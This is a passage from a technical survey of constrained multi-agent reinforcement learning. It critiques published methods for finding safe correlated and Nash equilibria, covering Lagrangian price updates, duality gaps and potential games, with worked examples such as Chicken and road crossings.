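for every player, state, recommended action $a^i$ and alternative $b$, where $a^{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions. A linear programme finds the occupancy measure with the fewest unsafe visits that satisfies these conditions and the flow equations. The algorithm turns that measure into a policy, lets the players follow it, and updates the estimates from the rewards they receive. It then solves the linear programme again with the new estimates. The experiments used 250 rounds.

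The left-hand side of the inequality is the regret, which is the player's expected gain from replacing one recommended action with another, weighted by how often the recommendation occurs. Zhang and colleagues report the largest regret over all players, states and pairs of actions, which should be zero or less in an equilibrium. A regret of 9 means that a player who makes the corresponding switch 1% of the time gains about 0.09 in total discounted reward. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a discounted total of 100.

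The constrained method uses the same alternation, but its linear programme maximises the players' total reward and adds the limit as a constraint. The comparison therefore changes both the objective and the limit.

### Results over three runs and twenty

The main results are averages over three runs, and an appendix gives averages and standard deviations over twenty. For the safety requirement they are:

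| Game and method | Unsafe time, 3 runs (%) | Regret, 3 runs | Unsafe time, 20 runs (%) | Regret, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hunters**, limit 0.05 | 2.313 | 9.171 | 1.20 ± 0.73 | 4.33 ± 1.78 |
| Hunters, limit 5 | 2.124 | 0.479 | 2.29 ± 2.44 | 1.05 ± 1.50 |
| Hunters, safest equilibrium | 14.129 | 0.044 | 11.49 ± 7.07 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Hunters, penalty 1.5 | 0.828 | 0.842 | 1.67 ± 1.62 | 2.81 ± 1.75 |
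| **Collect and Explore**, limit 0.05 | 0.242 | 1.266 | 0.48 ± 0.66 | 3.49 ± 7.28 |
| Collect and Explore, limit 25 | 16.802 | 0.419 | 13.93 ± 10.78 | 0.58 ± 1.09 |
| Collect and Explore, safest equilibrium | 0.419 | 0.002 | 2.23 ± 5.99 | 0.22 ± 0.67 |
| Collect and Explore, penalty 0.5 | 23.838 | 1.434 | 20.70 ± 16.81 | 0.07 ± 0.13 |
| **Fair Gamble**, limit 0.05 | 8.331 | 0.174 | 5.69 ± 5.93 | 0.19 ± 0.21 |
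| Fair Gamble, limit 5 | 9.65 | 0.391 | 6.54 ± 5.86 | 0.20 ± 0.21 |
| Fair Gamble, safest equilibrium | 1.225 | 0.164 | 8.05 ± 14.31 | 0.15 ± 0.34 |
| Fair Gamble, penalty 1.5 | 17.725 | 0.11 | 8.72 ± 14.34 | 0.18 ± 0.35 |

In Hunters, the strict limit produced little unsafe time, but at least one hunter had a strong incentive to deviate from the resulting policy. The alternative method produced a nearly stable policy that was unsafe about six times as often over three runs and nearly ten times as often over twenty. Although single runs of the alternative varied widely, the averages over twenty runs of each method differed by about 10 points, which is too much to be due to chance.

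The other two games give weaker evidence. In Collect and Explore, the alternative averaged 2.23% unsafe time with a standard deviation of 5.99, which suggests that most runs had almost none and a few had a lot. In Fair Gamble, the alternative's large advantage over the penalty after three runs nearly disappeared after twenty.

Choosing the limit in advance created a different problem in Collect and Explore, where the limit was loose. Agent 1 was out 14% of the time, well within the 25% limit, because a method that maximises reward is not designed to be safer than its limit requires. The alternative was safer in this game and also had lower regret.

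The alternative did little or no better on the frequency requirement than a policy that never visits the chosen states, which misses a target of 10% by 10 points. Over twenty runs, the alternative missed by an average of 7.7 points in Hunters, 9.6 in Fair Gamble and 11.4 in Collect and Explore.

### Why the strict limit failed

The runs with the strict limit of 0.05% unsafe time did not meet it. In Hunters, unsafe time was 2.313%, more than forty times the limit. Averaged over twenty runs, unsafe time exceeded 0.05% for all nine combinations of game and requirement.

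A correct solution of the linear programme would have met the limit, so either the limit was infeasible given the value estimates at the time or the solver failed for numerical reasons. The published averages don't show which. In Hunters, runs with the strict limit took about three times as long as runs with a limit of 5, which suggests that the solver had trouble finding a solution. In Fair Gamble, the solutions with the strict limit also violated the flow equations by about 11 visits out of 100 on average, so the reported unsafe time may not correspond to any real policy.

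The regret of 9.171 came from a policy that neither met the 0.05% limit nor was an equilibrium, so it does not measure how much regret meeting that limit would cause. A solver that reports infeasible problems would have given the designer a warning instead of a policy.

### Safe equilibria that the alternative missed

Under their rules, all three games seem to have equilibria with no unsafe time, except possibly the first step. This suggests that the Hunters result does not reflect a trade-off between safety and stability, although it looks like one.

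In Fair Gamble, every gambler's expected earnings are zero under every joint policy, so every joint policy is a correlated equilibrium, including those that avoid the third game. The true regret is therefore always zero, and the measured regrets of 0.15 to 0.20 are estimation errors. If such errors make the third game look slightly profitable for one gambler, the linear programme may reject safe policies that are in fact equilibria. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar weakness in Nash-Q, an older learning method that also solves a small game in each state. When several equilibria exist, small estimation errors may change which one Nash-Q selects.

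In Collect and Explore, agent 2 can explore while the other two agents collect food, which means agent 1 never explores. This arrangement earns the highest possible shared reward, so no agent can gain by deviating.

In Hunters, suppose that the rewards from the three hunters' actions add up and that a hunter who is outside can return at once to guard. The hunters can then take turns, so that at each step one leaves to hunt while the one who hunted last returns to guard with the third. The one who hunts earns 2 and the others earn 1.1 each. If one of the guards hunted as well, only one guard would be left and the penalty of 3 would outweigh any gain. A hunter who skipped a turn would earn 1.5 instead of 2, and if a fair draw then decided who went next, skipping would not benefit them in the long run either. Two hunters are always in the village, so this equilibrium meets the safety requirement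 at every step.

If this reading of the rules is right, Hunters has an equilibrium with less unsafe time than the 11% to 14% that the algorithm reached.

One possible reason is that the alternation can get stuck. *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) describes a game in which two players each receive a reward of 1 per step while both cooperate, and the game ends as soon as either defects. Defecting always gives a higher reward in the current step, but with a discount factor of 2/3, cooperating forever has a value of 3, which is enough to make it an equilibrium. If the end of the game is the unsafe state, the safest equilibrium is to cooperate forever. But if the current policy is to defect, the algorithm estimates that continuing has no value, since the players would end the game at the next step. Defecting then looks better, so the linear programme allows only defection, and the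 next round of learning confirms the estimate. The algorithm therefore stays at the least safe equilibrium, though it would have stayed at the safest if it had started from cooperation.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges under a strong assumption. In every round and state, the chosen policy must give every player the highest expected value that any joint policy could give. This can hold when the players share all rewards, as in Collect and Explore. It fails in Hunters, because each hunter does best by hunting while the other two guard. It also fails in Chicken, where each player does best when only the other gives way.

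They report that the algorithm converged in practice without the assumption. Their evidence is that the amount of unsafe time levelled off during learning, but this would also happen if the algorithm were stuck at a bad equilibrium. A fast method that always works is unlikely to exist, because Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2023), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that even approximating a weaker kind of stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard with two players, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm.

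### Using the safest equilibrium to set the threshold

Even a perfect version of the alternative would not guarantee a given level of safety. At the second road crossing, the safest equilibrium in which drivers ignore the state leaves the crossing unsafe 21.4% of the time. A designer who needed at most 15% would still receive this policy and would have to notice that it exceeded the limit.

Minimising unsafe time also means accepting any loss of reward for the smallest gain in safety, and it gives no way to choose between equally safe equilibria. At the first crossing, for example, it would give no reason to prefer the best symmetric equilibrium to the lopsided ones, in which one driver always gives way. Zhang and colleagues recognise that several equilibria may tie and leave the choice between them to future work.

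The two approaches work better together. The minimum unsafe time of any correlated equilibrium is also the lowest threshold that leaves a feasible correlated equilibrium. A designer could compute this minimum first, set the threshold at or above it, and look for the equilibrium with the highest reward under that threshold. This answers the complaint that the designer must choose the threshold blindly, but only if the computed minimum is reliable.

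Gan and Majumdar's algorithm makes it reliable but takes a lot of computation. They add a coordinator who recommends actions and has its own reward, such as the negative of unsafe time. For each state, the algorithm keeps a set of payoff combinations, each listing a total payoff for the coordinator and for every player. It starts with every combination that could conceivably occur and repeatedly discards those that no equilibrium could support. To support a combination, the coordinator needs a lottery over joint actions and a promised future payoff after each outcome, chosen so that no player gains by disobeying. The promises must come from the sets that remain, and they can be worse for a player who disobeyed. When the sets stop shrinking, the algorithm picks the combination that is best for the coordinator.

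The resulting policy depends on the history of play, so it can include threats that are impossible in Zhang and colleagues' policies, which depend only on the current state. Gan and Majumdar prove that the coordinator's payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any exact equilibrium achieves, and that no player can gain more than $\delta$ by disobeying a recommendation. If the cost were unsafe time, the designer would know the minimum unsafe time to within $\varepsilon$.

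For a fixed number of players and a fixed discount factor, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game, but the computation is still large. The algorithm rounds payoffs to a grid with spacing $(1-\gamma)\min(\varepsilon, \delta/2)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For a discount factor of 0.99, an error of one percentage point in unsafe time and $\delta = 0.02$, the spacing is 0.0001. In Hunters, the algorithm must track four payoffs, so the grid has about $10^{16}$ points for each state.

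### Fixed penalties in the reward

A designer can also subtract a fixed penalty from every player's reward in unsafe states and then solve the new game without a limit, but an equilibrium of the new game may not be an equilibrium of the original. Suppose that in Chicken both players lose 3 whenever either is aggressive. Against a peaceful opponent, a player now gets 8 from peace and 7 from aggression. Against an aggressive one, the player gets 0 from peace and −3 from aggression. Peace is better in both cases, so mutual peace is the only correlated equilibrium of the new game, although it is not an equilibrium of the original.

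Whether this matters depends on whether the penalty applies to the players' actual rewards. If an authority enforces it, mutual peace is stable. If the designer only adds it to the rewards during training, either player can still gain 2 by switching to aggression under the original rewards. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with penalties in nine additional runs and compared their regret in the penalized and original games. Regret was larger in the original game in seven of the runs.

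The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. A penalty of 1.5 kept unsafe time low in Hunters, but in Collect and Explore a penalty of 0.5 left agent 1 outside about a fifth of the time. In principle 0.5 was enough, because the agents earn the same reward without the penalty if agent 2 explores instead. The failure seems to come from the learning method, so a larger penalty might not have fixed it.

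Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2024), in *Convex Markov Games*, use a penalty that starts only above a chosen level. Two robots carry packages in a simulated warehouse, and moving fast is dangerous when both are at the pickup point. Each robot is penalized only if it spends more than 10% of discounted time moving fast there, in proportion to the excess. The penalty reduced the share of fast moves from 69% to 42%. These percentages appear to cover only the times when both robots are at the pickup point, so they do not show whether the robots stayed below the 10% level. The resulting policy is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game with the penalty, so it also relies on the penalty being part of the robots' objectives.

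### Later work on selecting equilibria

Research since 2025 has mostly selected equilibria for total reward. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks to maximise the players' total reward while keeping each player's estimated regret below a tolerance. In a simulated orchard where apples grow back more slowly if the players pick too many, the method earned a total reward of 134, compared with 117 for a standard method. The same design could minimise unsafe time instead, but the paper does not test this.

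One of their results shows a risk of treating equilibrium as a learned constraint. Their method reached mutual cooperation in a 25-step Prisoner's Dilemma, and they count this as a success. But in any single round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Mutual cooperation is then not an equilibrium, although the method is meant to find policies with low regret. If the objective were safety, the same kind of error could produce a policy that looked safe but that players would abandon.

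Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, deal with a coordinator who is unsure of the players' payoffs. They study one-shot games, where a linear programme can find the best equilibrium for any linear objective. They require each recommendation to remain worth obeying with a chosen probability, which adds a safety margin to every equilibrium condition. Suppose that at the second crossing the coordinator's estimate of what a driver gains by disobeying has a standard error of 0.5, and the coordinator wants 95% confidence. A driver told P then obeys reliably only if

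$$2p(P,P) - 3p(P,A) + 0.82\,[\,p(P,P) + p(P,A)\,] \le 0.$$

The highest probability of mutual peace falls from 0.43 to 0.28, and the lowest share of unsafe time rises from 21.4% to 24.4%. A threshold of 22% would leave some equilibria if the coordinator knew the payoffs exactly, but none at this level of confidence. Im and colleagues found that more confidence is not always better. In their simulations, the method reduced the coordinator's actual cost by up to 35% at intermediate confidence levels.

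## Replacing the threshold with a price

A fixed penalty on unsafe play is hard to set in advance. The Lagrangian method starts with a guess and lets the outcome correct it. It gives each cost a multiplier, which is a price per unit of cost, and repeats two steps. The players first find an equilibrium of the unconstrained game in which player $i$'s reward is $r^i - \lambda^i c^i$, where $\lambda^i$ is the current price. The price then changes according to how the resulting policy $\pi_k$ compares with the threshold:

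$$\lambda^i_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda^i_k + \eta\,[\,C^i(\pi_k) - \tau^i\,]\}.$$

The price rises while the cost is above the threshold and falls while the cost is below it, but never goes below zero. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the price changes.

Take Chicken played once, with a crash threshold of 0.1, and suppose the players always settle on the equilibrium in which both randomise independently. If a crash costs each player an extra $\lambda$, each is aggressive with probability $2/(5+\lambda)$, so the crash rate is $4/(5+\lambda)^2$. With a step size of 10, the method runs as follows:

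| Round | Price | Crash rate | Payoff to each player, before the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.160 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.128 | 6.29 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.116 | 6.40 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 0.106 | 6.49 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.101 | 6.54 |
| limit | 1.32 | 0.100 | 6.55 |

The result depends on which equilibrium the players find. If they had started with the best symmetric correlated equilibrium, which never leads to a crash, the price would have stayed at zero.

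### What the price measures

With a single decision-maker, the final price is the extra reward available per unit of relaxed threshold. In a game, this is true only for one player at a time, with the other players' strategies held fixed. At the end of the example, each player is aggressive 31.6% of the time. If the limit rose from 0.10 to 0.11 and Column did not react, Row could be aggressive 3.2 percentage points more often. Row gains 0.42 each time it switches to being aggressive, so its reward would rise by about 0.013, or 1.32 per unit of threshold.

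But the higher limit applies to both players, so Column would react. In the new equilibrium both are more aggressive, and each player's payoff falls from 6.55 to 6.46. A designer who loosened the limit because of the 1.32 price would therefore make both players worse off.

### When the price keeps rising

At the first road crossing, no policy keeps unsafe time below 10%. If the limit is 5%, unsafe time exceeds it by at least 0.05 in every round, so with a step size of 1 the price is at least 50 after 1,000 rounds and keeps rising. A price that keeps rising is therefore a sign that the threshold may be infeasible.

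The price can also rise forever when feasible policies exist. In Ni and colleagues' game without an equilibrium, the two players could meet both requirements together. Player 1 needs the outcome (1,1) at least half the time, but Player 2 gains by switching to action 2 whenever Player 1 plays 1. No price on either player's cost changes that, so (1,1) never occurs in an equilibrium of the priced game, and Player 1's price rises by half the step size in every round.

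A slow climb may also mean that the right price is high. At the second crossing, where each aggressive driver adds 0.2 to the risk of an unsafe state, a limit of 15% requires a price of about 6.9 per unsafe step if the drivers randomise independently. With a step size of 1, the price takes about 43 rounds to get halfway to that value, and at first it looks much like a price that will never settle.

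The strong Slater condition rules out endless growth. Suppose a player's total reward lies between 0 and $B$, and the player always has some deviation that brings its cost to $\tau - \xi$ or less. In an equilibrium of the priced game, obeying must be worth at least as much as that deviation:

$$V(\pi) - \lambda C(\pi) \;\ge\; -\lambda(\tau - \xi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad C(\pi) \;\le\; \tau - \xi + \frac{B}{\lambda}.$$

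Once the price exceeds $B/\xi$, the cost is below the threshold and the price falls. Chen and colleagues use this reasoning to cap prices at twice $B/\xi$. A price that grows without limit is a warning, and a cap can hide it because the price stops at the cap instead. A designer who uses a cap should check whether the price is stuck at it.

### From a priced equilibrium to a constrained one

An equilibrium of the priced game is not always an equilibrium of the constrained game. In round 1 of the example it was not even feasible. But it is a constrained correlated equilibrium if it meets every threshold and each price is zero unless its threshold binds. If $\phi$ is a feasible deviation, then

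$$V(\phi \circ \pi) \;\le\; V(\pi) + \lambda\,[\,C(\phi \circ \pi) - C(\pi)\,] \;\le\; V(\pi) + \lambda\,[\,\tau - C(\pi)\,] \;=\; V(\pi).$$

The first step holds because $\pi$ is an equilibrium at the price $\lambda$, the second because $\phi$ is feasible, and the last because either the price or the slack is zero.

Chen and colleagues' duality theorem, explained below, gives the converse. If the strong Slater condition holds, then for every constrained correlated equilibrium there are prices, possibly different for each player, that make it an ordinary correlated equilibrium of the priced game.

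Replacing the threshold with a price can enforce some policies that earlier seemed to require an authority who could see the mediator's recommendations. The 7.4 policy in Chicken never leads to a crash, but a player told to play P gains 0.75 on average by switching to A. One such switch in four causes a crash, so fining each player 3 after every crash removes the gain. The authority needs to see only crashes, and nobody pays if both players obey. The required fine is 33 if the mediator recommends peace to both players 90% of the time, and it grows without limit as that share approaches 100%.

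The same approach works for the 7.5 policy under a minimum total payoff of 15. Charging each player between 0.2 and 0.67 for every unit by which the total falls short of 16 makes both recommendations worth following. The authority does not need to work out who was aggressive, because both players pay. It could return the average charge to the players as a fixed sum without changing their incentives.

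*Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) presents an early method of this kind, which learns correlated equilibria of the priced game. Chen and colleagues object that its definition of equilibrium requires neither the policy nor the deviations to be feasible, so they define equilibrium in the original game instead.

### Why duality needs randomised deviations

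Chen and colleagues use the constrained correlated equilibrium with randomised deviations. Their written definition can be read as requiring a deviation to meet every player's thresholds, but in their analysis they check only the deviating player's, so the analysis deals with playerwise constraints.

They use a small game to show why randomised deviations matter. Two players each choose 0 or 1 and earn the number they choose, and the expected sum must be between 0.6 and 1.4. Suppose both toss a fair coin. If one player switched to always choosing 1, the expected sum would rise to 1.5, and if that player switched to always choosing 0, it would fall to 0.5, so neither deviation is feasible. But a player can choose 1 with probability 0.9, which brings the expected sum to exactly 1.4 and raises that player's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, so tossing fair coins is an equilibrium only if players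 cannot randomise their deviations.

The same game illustrates duality. With a price of 1 on the sum, the player is credited for any part of the 1.4 it leaves unused and charged for any excess. Keeping to the coin is then worth $0.5 + 0.4$, always choosing 1 is worth $1 - 0.1$, and always choosing 0 is worth $0 + 0.9$. All three equal 0.9, and no other price makes the best of them worth less. The best feasible randomised deviation also earns 0.9, so the duality gap is zero. If only deterministic deviations were allowed, the best feasible one would earn 0.5, leaving a gap of 0.4.

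Chen and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for every joint policy and every player under the strong Slater condition. The proof describes each deviation by the probabilities of all possible runs of the game. Reward and cost are linear in these probabilities, and the probabilities achievable with randomised deviations form a closed, convex set, so a standard minimax theorem applies. Their result covers one player's best deviation while the joint policy stays fixed. The right price for each player changes with the policy, so the result does not provide a single set of prices for the whole game.

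Duality is harder to use when players must randomise independently. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) shows that solving the Lagrangian problem may then fail to return a feasible Nash policy.

### What Chen and colleagues' algorithm finds

Their algorithm updates the prices for $T$ rounds with a step size of $1/\sqrt{T}$. In each round, it finds an approximate correlated equilibrium of the priced game, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$. At the end, it picks one of the $T$ policies at random. They prove that the expected gain from the best feasible deviation and the expected violation are both at most $\varepsilon$ plus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to constant factors. If the existing algorithm V-learning is used to find the equilibria, the number of samples grows as $H^9SA^2/\varepsilon^4$ up to logarithmic factors,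 where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the largest number of actions any player has. Halving the error takes 16 times as many samples, and doubling the game's length $H$ takes 512 times as many.

The bound on violation is not correct as printed. Suppose a player can take a risk, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or play safe, with a reward and cost of 0. The threshold is 0.5, so the best feasible policy takes the risk half the time. In the priced game, the player always takes the risk when the price is below 1 and never takes it when the price is above 1. The price rises to 1 and then oscillates around it, so the player alternates between the two actions. The cost exceeds the threshold by 0.5 in about half the rounds, so the expected violation in a randomly chosen round stays near 0.25 however many rounds there are.

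The proof compares the actual prices with a benchmark price that must stay the same in every round, but it wrongly chooses a new benchmark each round, according to whether that round's policy exceeds the threshold. The weaker claim that the average cost over all rounds approaches the threshold does hold in the example, because safe rounds make up for risky ones.

The bound on the gain from deviating also lets a loss in one round offset a gain in another. In a safe round, the player could gain 0.5 by taking the risk half the time. In a risky round, every feasible deviation loses at least 0.5. The average gain is zero, but neither round's policy is close to a constrained equilibrium. Bernasconi and colleagues had already objected that the algorithm satisfies the incentive conditions only in expectation, which is not enough when the set of equilibria may not be convex.

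A mediator could instead draw one of the rounds in secret and follow that round's policy. In the example, the player would then take the risk half the time, which is optimal. In general, a player who applies the same deviation $\phi$ whichever round the mediator draws gains at most

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k} \lambda_k\,[\,C(\phi \circ \pi_k) - \tau\,]$$

plus a small error. If the prices have settled near some value $\lambda^*$, this is roughly $\lambda^*$ times the deviation's average excess cost, which is zero or less for any feasible deviation. The mixture is then an approximate constrained correlated equilibrium. If the prices keep moving, a player may be able to profit by incurring more cost in some rounds and less in others, and the argument fails.

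Chen and colleagues say that algorithms can compute their equilibrium in polynomial time. But *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding even one approximate constrained correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete. The two results are compatible if the polynomial-time algorithm guarantees only averages over rounds, but they would conflict if it reliably produced a policy that was nearly feasible and nearly stable. The hardness result also implies that prices cannot settle quickly in every game unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time.

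### Two opponents who share a budget

Learning is more tractable when the players' interests are exactly opposed and only their rewards and a shared budget connect them. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies such a game over many episodes. One player tries to minimise a reward that the other tries to maximise, and the sum of their expected costs must be at most $b$. Each player has its own state, which the other's actions do not affect, so neither road crossing is a game of this kind.

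The players do not know the transition probabilities. They estimate them from past episodes, keep a range of plausible values, and choose policies that look best within that range. This gives them a reason to explore. The shared price rises or falls with the estimated excess cost.

The reward function may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but the costs must vary randomly around fixed averages. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier result that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation low if the costs also change arbitrarily. They also assume that some pair of policies meets the budget with room to spare, which is weaker than assuming that each player can do so alone.

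They prove that regret and violation over $T$ episodes both grow at most in proportion to

$$(|X| + |Y|)\,L\,\sqrt{T\,(|A| + |B|)},$$

where $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of states for the two players, $|A|$ and $|B|$ their numbers of actions, and $L$ the number of steps in an episode. With 10 states and 2 actions each and 5 steps, this is $200\sqrt{T}$ before constant factors. The average per episode falls to 1 only after 40,000 episodes, in a game where the total cost of an episode cannot exceed 10.

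Violation and regret both let some episodes offset others. Violation is the total excess over the threshold across all episodes, or zero if that total is negative, so episodes below the threshold cancel episodes above it. Regret compares each player's policies with a constrained Nash equilibrium chosen in hindsight, with the opponent playing its part of that equilibrium. A player who exceeds the threshold may do better than it would at the equilibrium, which counts as negative regret.

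### A sequence of policies as the solution

Das and colleagues accept that the sequence may contain no single policy that is a solution, so they prove a result about the sequence as a whole. For common thresholds, and ignoring their solver's running time, they show that the stationary Nash equilibria the solver finds at successive prices together form a nonstationary constrained Nash equilibrium, one whose policies change over time.

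Their opening illustration has two hunters who can catch hares alone or a stag together, and who must spend part of their time at a resting station. To add a price to this example, suppose hunting earns each hunter 1 per step and the hunters must rest at least a third of the time. The cost is then the share of time spent away from the station, with a threshold of 2/3. Both hunters always hunt if the price is below 1 and always rest if it is above 1. A block of hunting exceeds the threshold by 1/3 and a block of rest is 2/3 below it, so the hunters settle into two blocks of hunting for each block of rest. They meet the threshold in the long run but exceed it in two blocks out of three.

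Das and colleagues tested the method on a game in which all agents have the same reward. When agents are rivals, the definition of equilibrium is incomplete because it covers only deviations that leave the other players' sequence of policies fixed. When the method runs, the prices respond to the costs that players actually incur, so one player's deviation can change what the others do. A hunter who skipped rest early on would push up the price and make the other hunter rest more, which could benefit the first hunter if the two were competing for the same hares.

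### Violations during learning

In the Chicken example at the start of this section, the crash rate approached the limit but exceeded it in every round. As long as the price never falls to zero, the total excess over the whole process equals the rise in the price divided by the step size. That is 0.13 expected crashes with a step size of 10, and 1.3 with a step size of 1.

Larger steps reduce the total only up to a point. With a step size of 100, the price alternates between 0 and 6, and the crash rate between 0.160 and 0.033. The average crash rate is 0.097, which meets the limit, but in every other round the crash rate exceeds the limit by more than 50%.

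Starting with a high price can keep the crash rate from exceeding 0.1. If the price starts at 5 with a step size of 10, the crash rate begins at 0.04 and rises towards 0.1. This works because the players in the example move straight to the new equilibrium whenever the price changes. Real learners have to find it by trial and error. V-learning, for instance, tries out many policies within each round. Chen and colleagues' bounds apply only to the policy it finally returns, so a system that learned this way on a real road could have many crashes that the bounds do not cover.

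In the more recent *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cooperating agents learn separate estimates of reward and cost. Neither estimate depends on the price, so both remain valid when the price changes. The prices move more slowly than the estimates, and the paper proves that the average price approaches the optimal price if duality holds. It concludes that the resulting policy is optimal for the constrained problem, but this does not always follow. In the example of the player who can take a risk, the optimal price is 1, and at that price taking the risk every time is as good as any other policy, even though it breaks the limit.

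*Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) proves that in at least one of $M$ rounds, the squared error is at most about $1/\sqrt{M}$, up to logarithmic factors, plus terms that do not shrink with more rounds. Halving the shrinking part of the bound takes about four times as many rounds. The theorem does not identify which round meets the bound, so the agents may not have a good policy if they stop at the last one.

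For a single decision-maker, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses the final policy instead of an average. The method adds a small term, with weight $\mu$, that discourages high prices. At the solution of this modified problem, the cost exceeds a binding threshold by exactly $\mu\lambda$. Adding the same term in Chicken with $\mu = 0.01$ would make the price settle at 1.02 and the crash rate at 0.110. A designer could allow for this excess by setting the threshold slightly below the limit that the players must meet.

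## Congestion games in which agents randomise independently

Many of the equilibria discussed so far relied on a mediator to link the players' choices. Drivers choosing a route usually have no mediator, so each randomises independently and only product policies are available. In some of these games, a single function, called the potential, describes every player's incentives, which makes constrained Nash equilibria easier to find.

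A Markov game with such a function is a Markov potential game. The potential $\Phi$ gives a number to each product policy. When one player changes its policy from $\pi^i$ to $\hat\pi^i$ and the others keep theirs, the player's expected reward changes by the same amount as the potential:

$$V^i(\hat\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) - V^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) = \Phi(\hat\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) - \Phi(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}).$$

The standard example of a potential game is a congestion game, in which the value of a road to a driver depends on how many others use it. A game in which all members of a team receive the same reward is also a potential game, with that expected reward as the potential.

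As in the earlier game with identical rewards, if all agents share the same constraints, the feasible product policy with the highest potential is a constrained Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium therefore exists whenever some product policy is feasible, even without a Slater condition. Finding one can be hard, because the set of feasible product policies may be nonconvex or even disconnected.

### Two drivers and two roads

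In this invented example, two drivers each choose road A or road B. Driver 1 lives near A and driver 2 near B. Each earns 2 for taking its nearer road and loses 1 if both take the same road:

| | Driver 2 takes A | Driver 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 takes A** | 1, −1 | 2, 2 |
| **Driver 1 takes B** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Each driver does better on its nearer road whatever the other does, so without a limit the only equilibrium is (A,B). Let $p$ be the probability that driver 1 takes A and $q$ the probability that driver 2 does. They share a road with probability

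$$S = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac12 + 2\left(p - \tfrac12\right)\left(q - \tfrac12\right),$$

and the potential is $2p + 2(1-q) - S$.

Suppose $S$ must be at most $\tau$. The policies (A,B) and (B,A) both give $S = 0$, but averaging them driver by driver makes each driver choose A or B with equal probability, which gives $S = 1/2$. If $\tau$ is below 1/2, one driver must favour A and the other B, so the feasible policies form two separate pieces, one around (A,B) and one around (B,A).

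In the piece around (B,A), both drivers would like to use their nearer road more often, but the other driver is usually there. Once $S$ reaches $\tau$, neither driver can use their nearer road any more often. Every policy in this piece with $S = \tau$ is therefore a constrained Nash equilibrium, although the drivers earn far less in total than the 4 they get at (A,B).

| Threshold | Share of product policies that are feasible | Pieces | Highest total payoff in a bad equilibrium |
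|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 76% | one | no bad equilibrium |
| 0.5 | 50% | two, touching at one point | no bad equilibrium |
| 0.4 | 24% | two | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | two | 0.01 |
| 0 | only (A,B) and (B,A) | two | 0 |

The original equilibrium meets all of these thresholds, but a threshold below 0.5 adds a curve of worse equilibria. At a threshold of 0.5, the drivers can leave (B,A). Driver 1 starts taking A half the time, which makes the risk of sharing a road 1/2 whatever driver 2 does. Driver 2 can then move to B, and driver 1 can move to A completely. With a mediator, the drivers could leave (B,A) at any threshold, because the mediator could gradually replace it with (A,B) without the drivers ever sharing a road.

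### Why prices can miss the best policy

Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues show in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* that using existing learning methods while adjusting a penalty on cost, as in the previous section, can fail. A designer could try this approach because a Markov potential game remains one when every player incurs the same penalty per unit of cost.

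In their counterexample, two agents share a reward of 3 if both play 1, 4 if both play 2, and 2 otherwise. The cost is 1 if both play 2 and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost must not exceed a threshold of 1/2. In the best feasible product policy, each agent plays 2 with probability $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71, and the expected reward is about 3.09.

No price leads the agents to this policy. If the price is below 1, they earn most when both always play 2, which costs twice what the threshold allows. If it is above 1, they earn most when both always play 1, which is feasible but earns only 3. At a price of exactly 1, these two policies are equally good, and both are better than the 3.09 policy.

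For each multiplier λ on the cost constraint, the designer maximises reward minus λ times cost, then adds λ times the permitted cost. The lowest such total over all λ is 3.5. The duality gap is the difference between this value and the highest reward the agents can achieve within the constraint by randomising independently, and it is about 0.41. A mediator could achieve 3.5 by telling both agents to play 1 with probability one half and both to play 2 otherwise.

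*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that for teams with a common reward, the duality gap is positive exactly when every best feasible joint policy is correlated. For any fixed Lagrange multipliers, a team has a best policy that does not randomise, so correlation does not change the best value. The dual method therefore always computes the value that the agents could reach with a mediator, even if they cannot reach it without one. Correlation between agents cannot arise when there is only one agent, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero in that case.

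A changing price can partly replace the mediator. In the counterexample, the price would move above and below 1, and both agents would play 2 in about half the rounds and 1 in the rest. They would average 3.5 at an average cost of 1/2, but roughly every other round would exceed the limit. Das and colleagues, whose method relies on such a sequence of policies, acknowledge that duality fails even for potential games.

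### Updating one agent at a time

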